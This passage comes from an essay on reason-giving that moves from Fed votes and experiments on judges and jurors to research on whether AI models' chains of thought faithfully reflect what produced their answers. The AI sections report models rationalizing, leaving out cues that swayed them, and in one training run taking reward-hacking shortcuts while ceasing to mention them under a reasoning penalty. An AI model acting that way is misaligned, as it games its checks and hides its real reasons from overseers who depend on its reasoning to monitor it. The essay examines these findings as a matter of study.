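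Fed governors have also started to dissent again, so publicity does not always produce conformity. In July 2025 Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted to cut rates when the majority held them steady, the first time since 1993 that two governors had dissented together. In December 2025 three members dissented, Stephen Miran in favor of a larger cut and two regional presidents in favor of no cut.

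Publishing votes may sometimes encourage dissent for the wrong reasons. In July 2025, Federal Reserve governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman dissented in favor of a rate cut. President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates and would soon choose the next chair, and commentators were discussing Waller as a candidate. The votes don't show whether this influenced either governor. Whatever their motives, both gave good reasons in published statements that pointed to a weakening job market, and employment figures released two days after the vote supported their assessment.

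Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, once reviewed transparency for the Bank of England and called it "an essential best practice for central banks", as Gardner and Woolley note. He has since shortened the Fed's statements and is now more sceptical of some kinds of disclosure. Each quarter the Fed publishes a chart of dots showing, without names, where each official expects interest rates to go. Blockworks reported that Warsh declined to add his own forecasts at his first meeting as chair, in June 2026.

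Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026) argues for the opposite reform, which is to publish officials' forecasts, expected rates and names together and without delay, so that Congress could ask an official why her forecasts keep going wrong or don't fit her preferred rates. The dots don't show whether an official who expects higher rates foresees faster inflation or is just less willing to tolerate it. The Fed already collects the forecasts that would show this, but it waits five years to publish them alongside each official's expected rate and ten years to add names.

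If the Fed linked each official's forecasts to her expected interest rates, her reasoning would be much easier to check, even without names. Adding names immediately is riskier, because an official who worries about standing out could move her forecast towards the chair's before anyone saw it. The Fed could publish the linked forecasts first and see whether they become more alike before deciding whether to add names.

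## Experiments on people who write reasons and people who read them

Economists can only observe the history of the Fed's transcripts, but experimenters can give two groups of judges the same case and ask only one group to write reasons before deciding. They can also add an irrelevant fact to the file and check whether it appears in the opinions. They can therefore sometimes tell what influenced a group of judges even when no judge mentions it.

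### Judges who write first

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) reports experiments on serving Chinese judges. Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), describes an early version, in which he gave 145 judges attending short courses in Zhejiang province a case about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. As the men fled on a motorcycle, she drove after them to get her wallet back, hit the motorcycle and killed one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter.

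Half of the judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected this one. Liu then randomly assigned the judges to decide immediately, write reasons first, or wait a minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
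|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited a minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Mentioning the bribe nearly tripled the sentence among judges who decided directly, and writing first removed about three-quarters of that increase. But each group had only about 25 judges, and the reduction was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The effect on verdicts was even less clear. Mentioning the bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and by 14 points among those who waited, but lowered it by 3 points among those who wrote. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

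Liu also checked whether writing reasons makes judges respond less to everything. In a theft case, half the judges learned that the thief had recently served a prison term for theft, which Chinese law requires them to count against him. This added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. Writing reasons seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact but not that of the relevant one.

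The one-minute wait worked about as well as writing and takes almost no effort, which is a problem for anyone who defends written opinions as a discipline on judges. But the wait leaves nothing for anyone else to examine.

In another of Liu's experiments, all the judges wrote reasons, and the only difference was whether they did so before or after deciding. In the case they judged, a poor man rushing his wife to hospital to give birth had hit someone with his motorcycle, and he owed more compensation than he could easily pay. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 65 percent (24 of 37) made him pay in full, as the law required, compared with 32 percent (14 of 44) of those who decided first. This is stronger evidence than the bribery result, although Liu calls the case a close one, and a reader may think the lenient judges were right.

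Judges who wrote first were also less confident. In the motorcycle case they rated their confidence at 56 percent on average, compared with 69 percent for those who decided first. An opinion that sounds certain may therefore be a bad sign, which fits Wald's warning about judges who make the outcomes of close cases look inevitable.

Appellate judges usually vote before anyone writes an opinion, which is the less promising order. Many also have law clerks draft their opinions. In the published article, Liu adds an experiment on this kind of delegation and finds that it reinforced the judges' biases.

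Katz and Zamir ran four experiments on cases where a formal rule conflicts with fairness. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Katz's research page, *Judicial Decision Making*, reports that judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to the formal rule. Schauer's theory may explain this, since anyone who writes down why one sympathetic tenant may pay late has to think about the other tenants who could cite the same reason. Whether this improves decisions depends on how good the rule is.

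The effect may occur only in people. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave similar cases to three language models and found that asking for reasons barely changed the models' answers.

### Jurors who have to explain a verdict

Spanish juries, unlike American ones, have to explain their verdicts. They answer a list of factual questions, vote on each, and give brief reasons and the evidence for each answer. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) tested how such requirements affect verdicts. In its first experiment, 267 people read about a maid who was suing her former employer for defamation. He had hinted that she stole a piece of jewellery, which later turned up in his house, and then repeated his suspicions to a club that might have hired her.

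Some participants only gave a verdict. Others also wrote down the support for each side, either before or after their verdict, but this made little difference to the verdicts. A fourth group answered four yes-or-no questions without giving an overall verdict, and the maid won only if all four answers went her way. Only 49 percent of this group thought she had proved that her employer acted with malice or reckless disregard, so at most 49 percent could have found for her, compared with about two-thirds of participants across the whole experiment.

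*Diverging Decisions?* raises the concern that such forms are unfair to plaintiffs and take power from juries. But the law required the maid to prove each of those points. Jurors who gave an overall verdict may have sided with her while doubting one, whereas the form made the verdict follow from the jurors' reasons.

The second experiment recruited 300 people, and the analysis kept 220 of them, in 49 mock juries. They heard a recorded trial lasting an hour and a quarter and then deliberated by video call. Of the 27 juries that answered the four questions and gave reasons for each answer, 25 (93 percent) cleared the employer, compared with 9 of the 22 (41 percent) that gave only a verdict. This difference overstates the form's effect, because the verdict-only juries had to be unanimous and eight of them failed to agree, while the others needed only a majority. Among juries that reached a result,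 25 of 27 with the form cleared the employer, compared with 9 of 14 without it. The form also combined questions with reasons, and the first experiment suggests that the questions accounted for most of the effect.

Writing reasons before deciding changed the decisions of Chinese judges but not those of American mock jurors. *Diverging Decisions?* suggests that this is because a defamation claim stirred up too little feeling for writing to calm. The researchers also wanted to test whether writing reasons reduces racial bias, but they found no such bias in the verdicts to reduce. In the first experiment, they signalled the maid's race only through her name, and 44 percent of participants got her race wrong when asked.

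### When expecting to explain oneself helps

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. They concluded that this expectation leads to more careful and self-critical thinking only under fairly demanding conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached their decisions than in the decisions themselves. People must also accept that the audience has a right to ask for their reasons.

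When these conditions are not met, people cope in easier ways. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they move their position towards it. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they put their effort into defending it, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. In an experiment that Tetlock and two colleagues published in 1989, people who expected to discuss political issues with someone whose views they did not know considered more sides of each issue. People who had already stated their position became more rigid and thought of more arguments in its favour.

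More thinking doesn't always lead to better judgment either. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied. They gave this useful fact less weight when they also read trivial details about him, and the effect was stronger among those who expected to justify their predictions. A person looking for something to say may use anything that resembles evidence. The bribe in Liu's experiment was different because any trained judge who stopped to think would recognize it as irrelevant.

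Liu's results on timing fit the review well. He also told some judges that law students would read and discuss their opinions without knowing who had written them, but this made no difference to the compensation they awarded. With about fifty judges, he could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result isn't surprising, because nobody could have held an anonymous judge to what she wrote.

The Fed's newcomers also fit this pattern, since they moved closer to the group only in the discussion where the chair had already made a proposal. Courts meet some of the conditions. A trial judge knows from the start that a higher court may review her reasons, and its judges are well informed and entitled to ask for them. But she may also know their views, which would let her choose reasons that please them.

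### What the written reasons leave out

The bribe still added about four months to the average sentence among judges who wrote first, though in groups this small that could be chance. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify improperly influenced decisions. Their experiments, again on serving Chinese judges, found that the judges rarely admitted the influence. Instead, they stretched or narrowed legal concepts, argued over whether a law applied, found or denied causation, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. A judge who disliked the corrupt official in the robbery case, for instance, could write that the danger had passed once the robbers fled, or that any driver should have foreseen the crash. Both are proper legal arguments that a judge who had never heard of the bribe might also make.

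Liu's dissertation describes a similar result from an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant than a sympathetic one. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

Judges also leave out influences that are nothing to be ashamed of. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that earlier decisions influenced the judges anyway, although the judges rarely said so in their reasons. Judges give the kinds of reasons that their readers will accept, so a difference between the stated reasons and the actual ones may reflect the rules for writing opinions more than any wish to deceive.

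None of these experiments shows whether the judges knew what had influenced them. In a 2005 study, a team of Swedish psychologists that included Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found that people can easily be wrong about their own choices. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a smile or earrings that only the woman they had rejected had. The researchers found these explanations as detailed and confident as those for real choices, and named the effect choice blindness.

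The effect also occurs with moral questions. In 2012 the same group asked 160 people to rate on a form how far they agreed with moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of the statements, and the experimenter asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently against the view they had expressed a few minutes earlier.

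Choice blindness is good evidence that a fluent and sincere explanation can be false, and that neither the speaker nor the listener may be able to tell. But participants chose between the photographs quickly and with nothing at stake, while a judge who has spent weeks on a case would surely notice if someone reversed her vote. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often judges misreport their reasons.

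Experimenters can detect these influences only because they compare groups who read files that differ in just one fact. An outsider can compare a judge's past opinions in a similar way, but the comparison is less reliable because real cases differ in many ways at once.

### What readers respond to

Oregon's experiments tested whether a page of reasons makes voters better informed. Other researchers have asked whether reasons make people more willing to accept a decision. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues tested this in 2014 with invented stories about decisions in schools. People accepted the procedure more readily when decision-makers explained themselves carefully, even if they had decided behind closed doors and explained afterwards. Letting people see the discussion itself increased acceptance further only when the participants behaved almost ideally,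 listening to one another and arguing on the merits.

This is encouraging for courts, which deliberate in private and then publish an opinion. But readers cannot tell whether a careful explanation written afterwards matches the actual deliberation, and a well-written rationalization would presumably have earned the same approval. De Fine Licht has also found that openness helps less when a decision involves trade-offs over human life and health than when it concerns culture or leisure. Published reasons may therefore do least to increase acceptance of the decisions that people most want explained.

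Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, tested how the style of an opinion affects the public's view of it. In their first experiment, 861 Americans watched police dashcam footage from a real case in which an officer ran a fleeing driver off the road and left him paralysed. They then read a news story with an excerpt from the court's opinion. Robinson and Evans varied which side won and how the court explained itself. The even-handed opinion called the case difficult, acknowledged that the loser had made a good point and admitted that the winner had exaggerated. The one-sided opinion said the answer was obvious and that anyone would see the facts the same way. The Supreme Court's opinion in the real case was closer to the one-sided version, holding that "no reasonable jury" could have believed the driver's account.

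Readers who liked the outcome rated the decision about 20 percent fairer than those who didn't. An even-handed opinion raised the rating by about 5 percent. A second experiment, with 1,785 people, used a dispute over a protest outside an abortion clinic. Agreement with the outcome mattered about ten times as much as the style of reasoning. Style did not affect whether people regarded courts as legitimate in either experiment.

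These opinions were short excerpts on subjects that Robinson and Evans chose because they divide people, so style may matter more in less divisive cases. Robinson and Evans compared two kinds of reasons, so their results can't show what would happen if a court gave none. Many readers also missed the difference between the two kinds. When asked in the first experiment whether the court had found the case hard or had recognized the loser's arguments, readers answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half if they had guessed.

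The results agree with much earlier work. Robinson and Evans mention a 2008 experiment in which people who read about a trial that went against their moral convictions were more likely to call the outcome unfair and to keep a pen they had borrowed.

A dissent can make people more or less willing to accept a ruling. In 2009 James Zink and two colleagues reported that people accepted a Supreme Court ruling more readily when it was unanimous, even if they disliked the result. This supports the early American justices' practice of avoiding dissents when their court was under attack. In 2014 Michael Salamone found that on prominent and divisive questions, a dissent could make people on the losing side more accepting, perhaps because it showed them that someone on the court had taken their view seriously. Some members of the minority in the French end-of-life convention gave a similar reason for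 wanting the convention's report adopted.

A judge who wants the public to accept a ruling on abortion therefore gains little by reasoning fairly. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, the public is close to the worst audience for such a ruling, because its views are known and it cares mainly about the result. If written reasons improve decisions, it is probably because of smaller audiences, such as appeal judges, opposing lawyers and colleagues who may dissent. Acceptance is also a poor measure of accountability, because a reader who rejects a decision for its bad reasons would count as a failure in these surveys, even though she is using the record as Bentham intended.

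### From the laboratory to the courtroom

The handbook chapter *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges as subjects, because lay people behave very differently from judges in legal tasks. By that standard, the mock-juror experiments are relevant to juries but not to judges. Liu recruited real judges, but they read short summaries on laptops and phones in class and typically spent three to six minutes on the robbery case. He acknowledges that judges in court have more time, fuller evidence and stronger reasons to be careful.

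Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, came closer to real conditions by giving 61 American federal judges realistic materials on a car accident and 50 minutes to decide. Sympathy for one of the parties had no detectable effect on their decisions. Careful work on a full file may already remove much of the bias that writing reduced in Liu's experiments. The sample may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect, and a car accident may provoke less feeling than a corrupt official.

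In the same experiment, however, Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that changing the applicable law changed the judges' decisions. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* warns that when neither the law nor the parties' characteristics explain most of the variation between judges, researchers cannot attribute the rest to either. Judges who read the same law and facts may honestly disagree about what the law requires, so the finding supports legal realism less clearly than a legal realist would claim.

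Experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when the same judges write for years under their own names. Lu and Chen (2024), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, studied the opinions of US federal appeals judges from 1891 to 2013. On divided panels, and as midterm elections approached, judges dissented more often, yet their language and choice of precedents became less polarized. Scrutiny may have made them write more carefully while disagreeing more openly. They may also have explained more partisan votes in more neutral prose, in which case someone who read the opinions without counting the votes would have thought the judges were starting to agree more.

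## Tests of whether an AI model's stated reasons match what produced its answer

Researchers can test AI models in ways that Liu could not test his judges. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change one fact in the question, delete the model's reasoning, or read and alter the numbers inside the model while it writes. Their results are still mixed, and they disagree about what the tests measure.

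### How a model writes an answer and then a reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that produce a probability for every possible next token. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again. If a doctor describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease, the model produces the answer "yes" this way. If the doctor then asks why, the model produces its explanation the same way, from a text that now includes "yes".

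The procedure does not ensure that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer. The answer may have depended mainly on the patient's age, while the explanation cites his chest pain because medical texts often explain such diagnoses that way. Training also favours explanations that people find helpful and coherent. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer. That is probably too strong, because a model writing its explanation can still draw on some of the activations from when it wrote the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

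Before answering, many models now write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards the answer. Writing this text can change the answer, much as drafting an opinion can change a judge's decision when the opinion "won't write". But the model might also have given the same answer without it.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, Hutcheson's opinion in the patent case convinced a sceptical lawyer who knew that the judge had been waiting for a hunch.

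### Hidden cues

In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues published a test that much later work builds on or disputes. They gave models prompts containing a cue that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. The design resembles Liu's experiment with the bribe.

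Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They put hints about the answer into the prompts. When hints changed a model's answers, the share of cases in which it mentioned them was often below 20 percent. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites Turpin's work and a 2023 study that tampered with models' reasoning as evidence that chains of thought are often rationalizations.

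A 2026 paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, disputes that conclusion, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A judge can likewise be sincere without being candid. The argument is weaker when the hint changed the model's answer than when it only confirmed it, because the reader is then missing the fact that made the difference.

The results also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where a cue appears and how the model receives it, so a single percentage for how often models' stated reasons leave out what influenced their answers means little.

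Hidden cues have also become less useful for testing the best models because they change fewer of those models' answers, leaving researchers with few explanations to check. A model that ignores a cue has shown good judgment on that question, but researchers can't tell from this whether its stated reasons are faithful. In 2025 Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

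Cues can still sway models that grade other models' work. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked AI judges to compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. Without changing the summaries, they showed the judges correct source labels, swapped labels or an official-looking badge that carried no information. The labels and badges shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. Making a summary sound wordier or more confident also influenced the judges.

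### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

If someone explains truthfully how she decides, her explanation should help others guess her next decision. Schauer's account of commitment relies on a similar idea. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned it into a test that does not require tricking the model:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
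2. The researchers choose a second, similar case from the same set of data. The patient might be older but otherwise the same.
3. Another model, called the predictor, sees the first case, the first model's answer and the second case. It guesses how the first model will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each guess was right.

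This is a test of simulatability, meaning how well an observer can simulate the model. The raw gain is the predictor's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them:

raw gain = accuracy with − accuracy without

A predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points, however good the explanations are. The normalized gain therefore divides the raw gain by the most that the predictor could have gained:

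normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

For example, predictors guessed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly 72.50 percent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 percent of the time with them. Accuracy rose by 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, a normalized gain of about 34.7 percent, which means that errors fell by the same percentage.

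Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, and averaged the results from five predictors. The cases concerned such things as diabetes, employees likely to quit and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit someone. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Raw gain (points) | Normalized gain |
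|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 9.55 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 8.06 | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent across the 18 models. The first two models in the table had the lowest and highest gains. A small model scored best, and the more capable commercial models did not consistently outperform the less capable ones. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer did not help. The leading companies have since replaced these models, and the lack of a clear trend makes it hard to guess how the newer ones would score.

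An explanation might also help simply because it describes a sensible way to think about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. Models' explanations therefore seem to contain some information about their own decisions that an unrelated model's explanations lack. But the replacement explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though an unrelated model can only guess at the original model's reasons.

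The scores depend on the predictor too. Without explanations, predictors too often expected the second answer to differ from the first, and explanations reduced this mistake. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 35 percent of the time without explanations and 18 percent with them. The strongest predictor improved by about 5 points and the weakest by about 12, so a better-informed reader may learn less from the same text.

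Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6 to 8 percent for the leading commercial models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. If a judge did this, critics could compare the two written opinions, but someone who asked the model only once would see a respectable principle and no sign that the model applied it inconsistently.

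Explanations helped least in the moral dilemmas, where the average normalized gain was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent in the diabetes cases. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored minus 30.4 percent on the dilemmas, so readers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations. However, the sets of cases differ in many ways besides subject, so the subject may not be the cause of the gap.

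Models also vary their answers at random, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen 3 32B, a perfect predictor could have reached a normalized gain of 77.8 percent, but the model's explanations produced a gain of only 35.6 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding prejudice. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but they were more common when they differed in education. The models seem to have struggled to describe how they used complicated information. They also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about models that have one.

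### Supplying the fact that was missing

Someone who rejects a flat because it has no balcony should reconsider on learning that it has one. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this idea to six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

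One question asked which of two films had the director who died later, and came with short profiles of six films. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It did not switch when he instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, or when he added either sentence to the profile of a film it had not mentioned. (Rastogi had borrowed the sentence from another film's profile, so the date was wrong for this one, but the model had complained only that the profile lacked a date.)

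The stated reason did affect the answer here, but not in a sensible way. *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, so no date could have made it the right answer.

In the first group of tests, three models chose among four options in about 380 usable questions. In 25 of them, the missing fact made the model switch to the option it had rejected, but the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7. The difference remained significant after Rastogi adjusted for making twelve comparisons (p = 0.02; the usual threshold is 0.05). But it was only about one question in twenty, and it was not significant with six options or with three other models.

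Rastogi's main planned comparison failed. It tested whether the missing fact would also help an option the model had never mentioned. If a date of death counts in a film's favour, adding one should help any film that lacks it. With four options, the fact did not help significantly more than the irrelevant sentence (p = 0.24). With six options it did, but the result depended on a single model.

The strongest effect came from an irrelevant sentence. With six options, adding one to a film's profile was more likely to make the model choose that film if it was the rejected film than if it was the unmentioned one. The sentence worked only for the rejected film in 36 questions and only for the unmentioned film in 9 (p = 0.0008). The rejected film was usually the runner-up, so almost any change to its profile may be enough to make the model choose it. Adding the missing fact without also testing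 an irrelevant sentence would have led a researcher to overestimate how much the stated reason affected the choice.

Many of the reasons were also false. In about a third of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact cited as missing. A reader could catch this mistake by checking the profile, without knowing how the model works.

Small errors in the analysis can also change the results. An early version of Rastogi's software sometimes recorded a model as choosing the option it had just rejected, which would have raised the number of significant results from four to six. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

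### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs that a model has an answer before it reasons, much as Hutcheson's judge has a hunch before writing an opinion. They recorded the activations of five small open models at the last token before the models began to reason. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no". This gave a direction in the activations that points towards "yes". They then checked how well this direction predicted the model's answers to new questions.

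The measure of success was the chance that a question the model would answer "yes" scored higher than one it would answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The results were at least 0.98 when the models spotted anachronisms or judged social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 when they judged whether statements about sport were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems.

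Activations can predict an answer without causing it, so Cox and colleagues pushed them along the same direction while the models wrote. The answers often flipped, and more often than after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. After the push, it called the sentence plausible, and its reasoning included the claim that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning remained true but the conclusion did not follow from it.

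The Messi example is a very clear case of rationalization, since the researchers know what changed the answer and the model invented a fact to support it. But the researchers created this influence themselves. They also kept applying it while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have partly forced that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

The reasoning mattered more when the questions were harder. On logic problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent, which would be hard to explain if the text were only for show. A model's early answer can also change, much like a judge's provisional vote. Cox and colleagues found that models usually kept their answers when the reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis. When it was replaced with faulty reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

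Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model. They had some success predicting its answers in advance but could rarely change them. Their results therefore apply mainly to small models not trained to reason at length, and don't show how often the best current models reach an answer before writing out their reasoning.

### What happens when a model gives reasons first

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, found that asking a model for reasons before its answer can make quite a large difference to the answer. This implies that the answer is not always fixed in advance. They asked three open models to answer a survey about affordable housing in the role of various American residents. The models either only chose an answer, chose and then explained, or explained and then chose. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one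 given without any explanation, in 360 comparisons per column for each model.

| Model | Choice, then reasons | Reasons, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The models' answers vary a little at random, and the first column shows roughly how much. Giving reasons first added only about 9 points to this variation for Phi-4 but 34 for Gemma, whose answers also became less favourable to housing on average.

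Katz and Zamir found almost no such change when they gave legal cases to language models. The two results are compatible because the models, questions and instructions all differed. A survey question about how a made-up resident feels about a housing project has no right answer, so a model may be easier to sway on it than on a legal case.

These results suggest that it is hard to learn why a model gave a quick answer. Asking for its reasons afterwards may produce a rationalization, and asking for them first may change the decision. Asking first is still better for future decisions, provided that people use the answer that came with the reasons.

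Tapwal and colleagues made their AI judges follow a strict version of this order. The judge first had to write notes on each summary, quoting the source, and could not change the notes later. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and ranked them by score. This procedure greatly reduced the influence of misleading labels, and it worked better than telling the judge to reason through a list of criteria. The procedure resembles the list of questions that some of the American mock jurors had to answer.

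### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Training rewards a model for work that passes automatic checks, and the model sometimes finds a shortcut, such as code that passes the checks without solving the problem. Its chain of thought may mention the shortcut, which helps developers catch it. Developers could penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, but it might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

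Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of this from a small training run that was not part of any product. Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell sharply, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by about a quarter. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11 percent at the start of training to 36 percent at the end, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

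This was one small run, and Google had to infer the shortcuts from features of the solutions. But the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the model not to mention the shortcuts. Google could at least look at the solutions, whereas economists could not see what Fed governors said outside the transcribed meetings.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. A model with this ability could more easily keep an embarrassing reason out of its chain of thought, though having the ability doesn't show that it hides anything.

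### The dispute over what these tests measure

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. Many tests change the input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. This works only if a model treats similar inputs alike, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because of a missing comma. If researchers delete the words an explanation relied on, the model may fill the gap from general knowledge. Oddly edited text may also cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

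Rastogi's irrelevant sentence shows that this worry is justified and that a careful experimenter can measure the problem. Mayne and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using real cases instead of edited ones and by estimating how much of the error came from randomness. But their cases were mostly short lists of facts with a yes-or-no answer, and they have not shown how to extend the test to longer answers.

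In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a paper about models that explain human choices, Wang (2026) raises the deeper objection that a text can help people predict a decision without saying what caused it. To count as an explanation, Wang argues, the text should do better than an account by a narrator who knows only what the decision was. By that standard, most of the gain that Mayne and colleagues report does not count, because an unrelated model's explanation produced nearly as much. The rest is the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points that models had when explaining themselves. This is evidence of self-knowledge, but much weaker evidence than a gain of a third would be.

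Part of this dispute is over the definition of a faithful explanation, which Mayne and colleagues define as one that helps an observer predict the model's answers. That definition is good enough for a hospital that wants to know how a model will assess its next hundred patients, but not for a patient who suspects that the model gave too much weight to her sex, because an explanation can help predict most answers and still leave out what decided hers. She would learn more if someone changed only her sex in the file and asked the model again, a test that doesn't require the model's explanation.

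Researchers have also begun to check how reliable these tests are. Sun's thesis includes a method for doing this with existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness.

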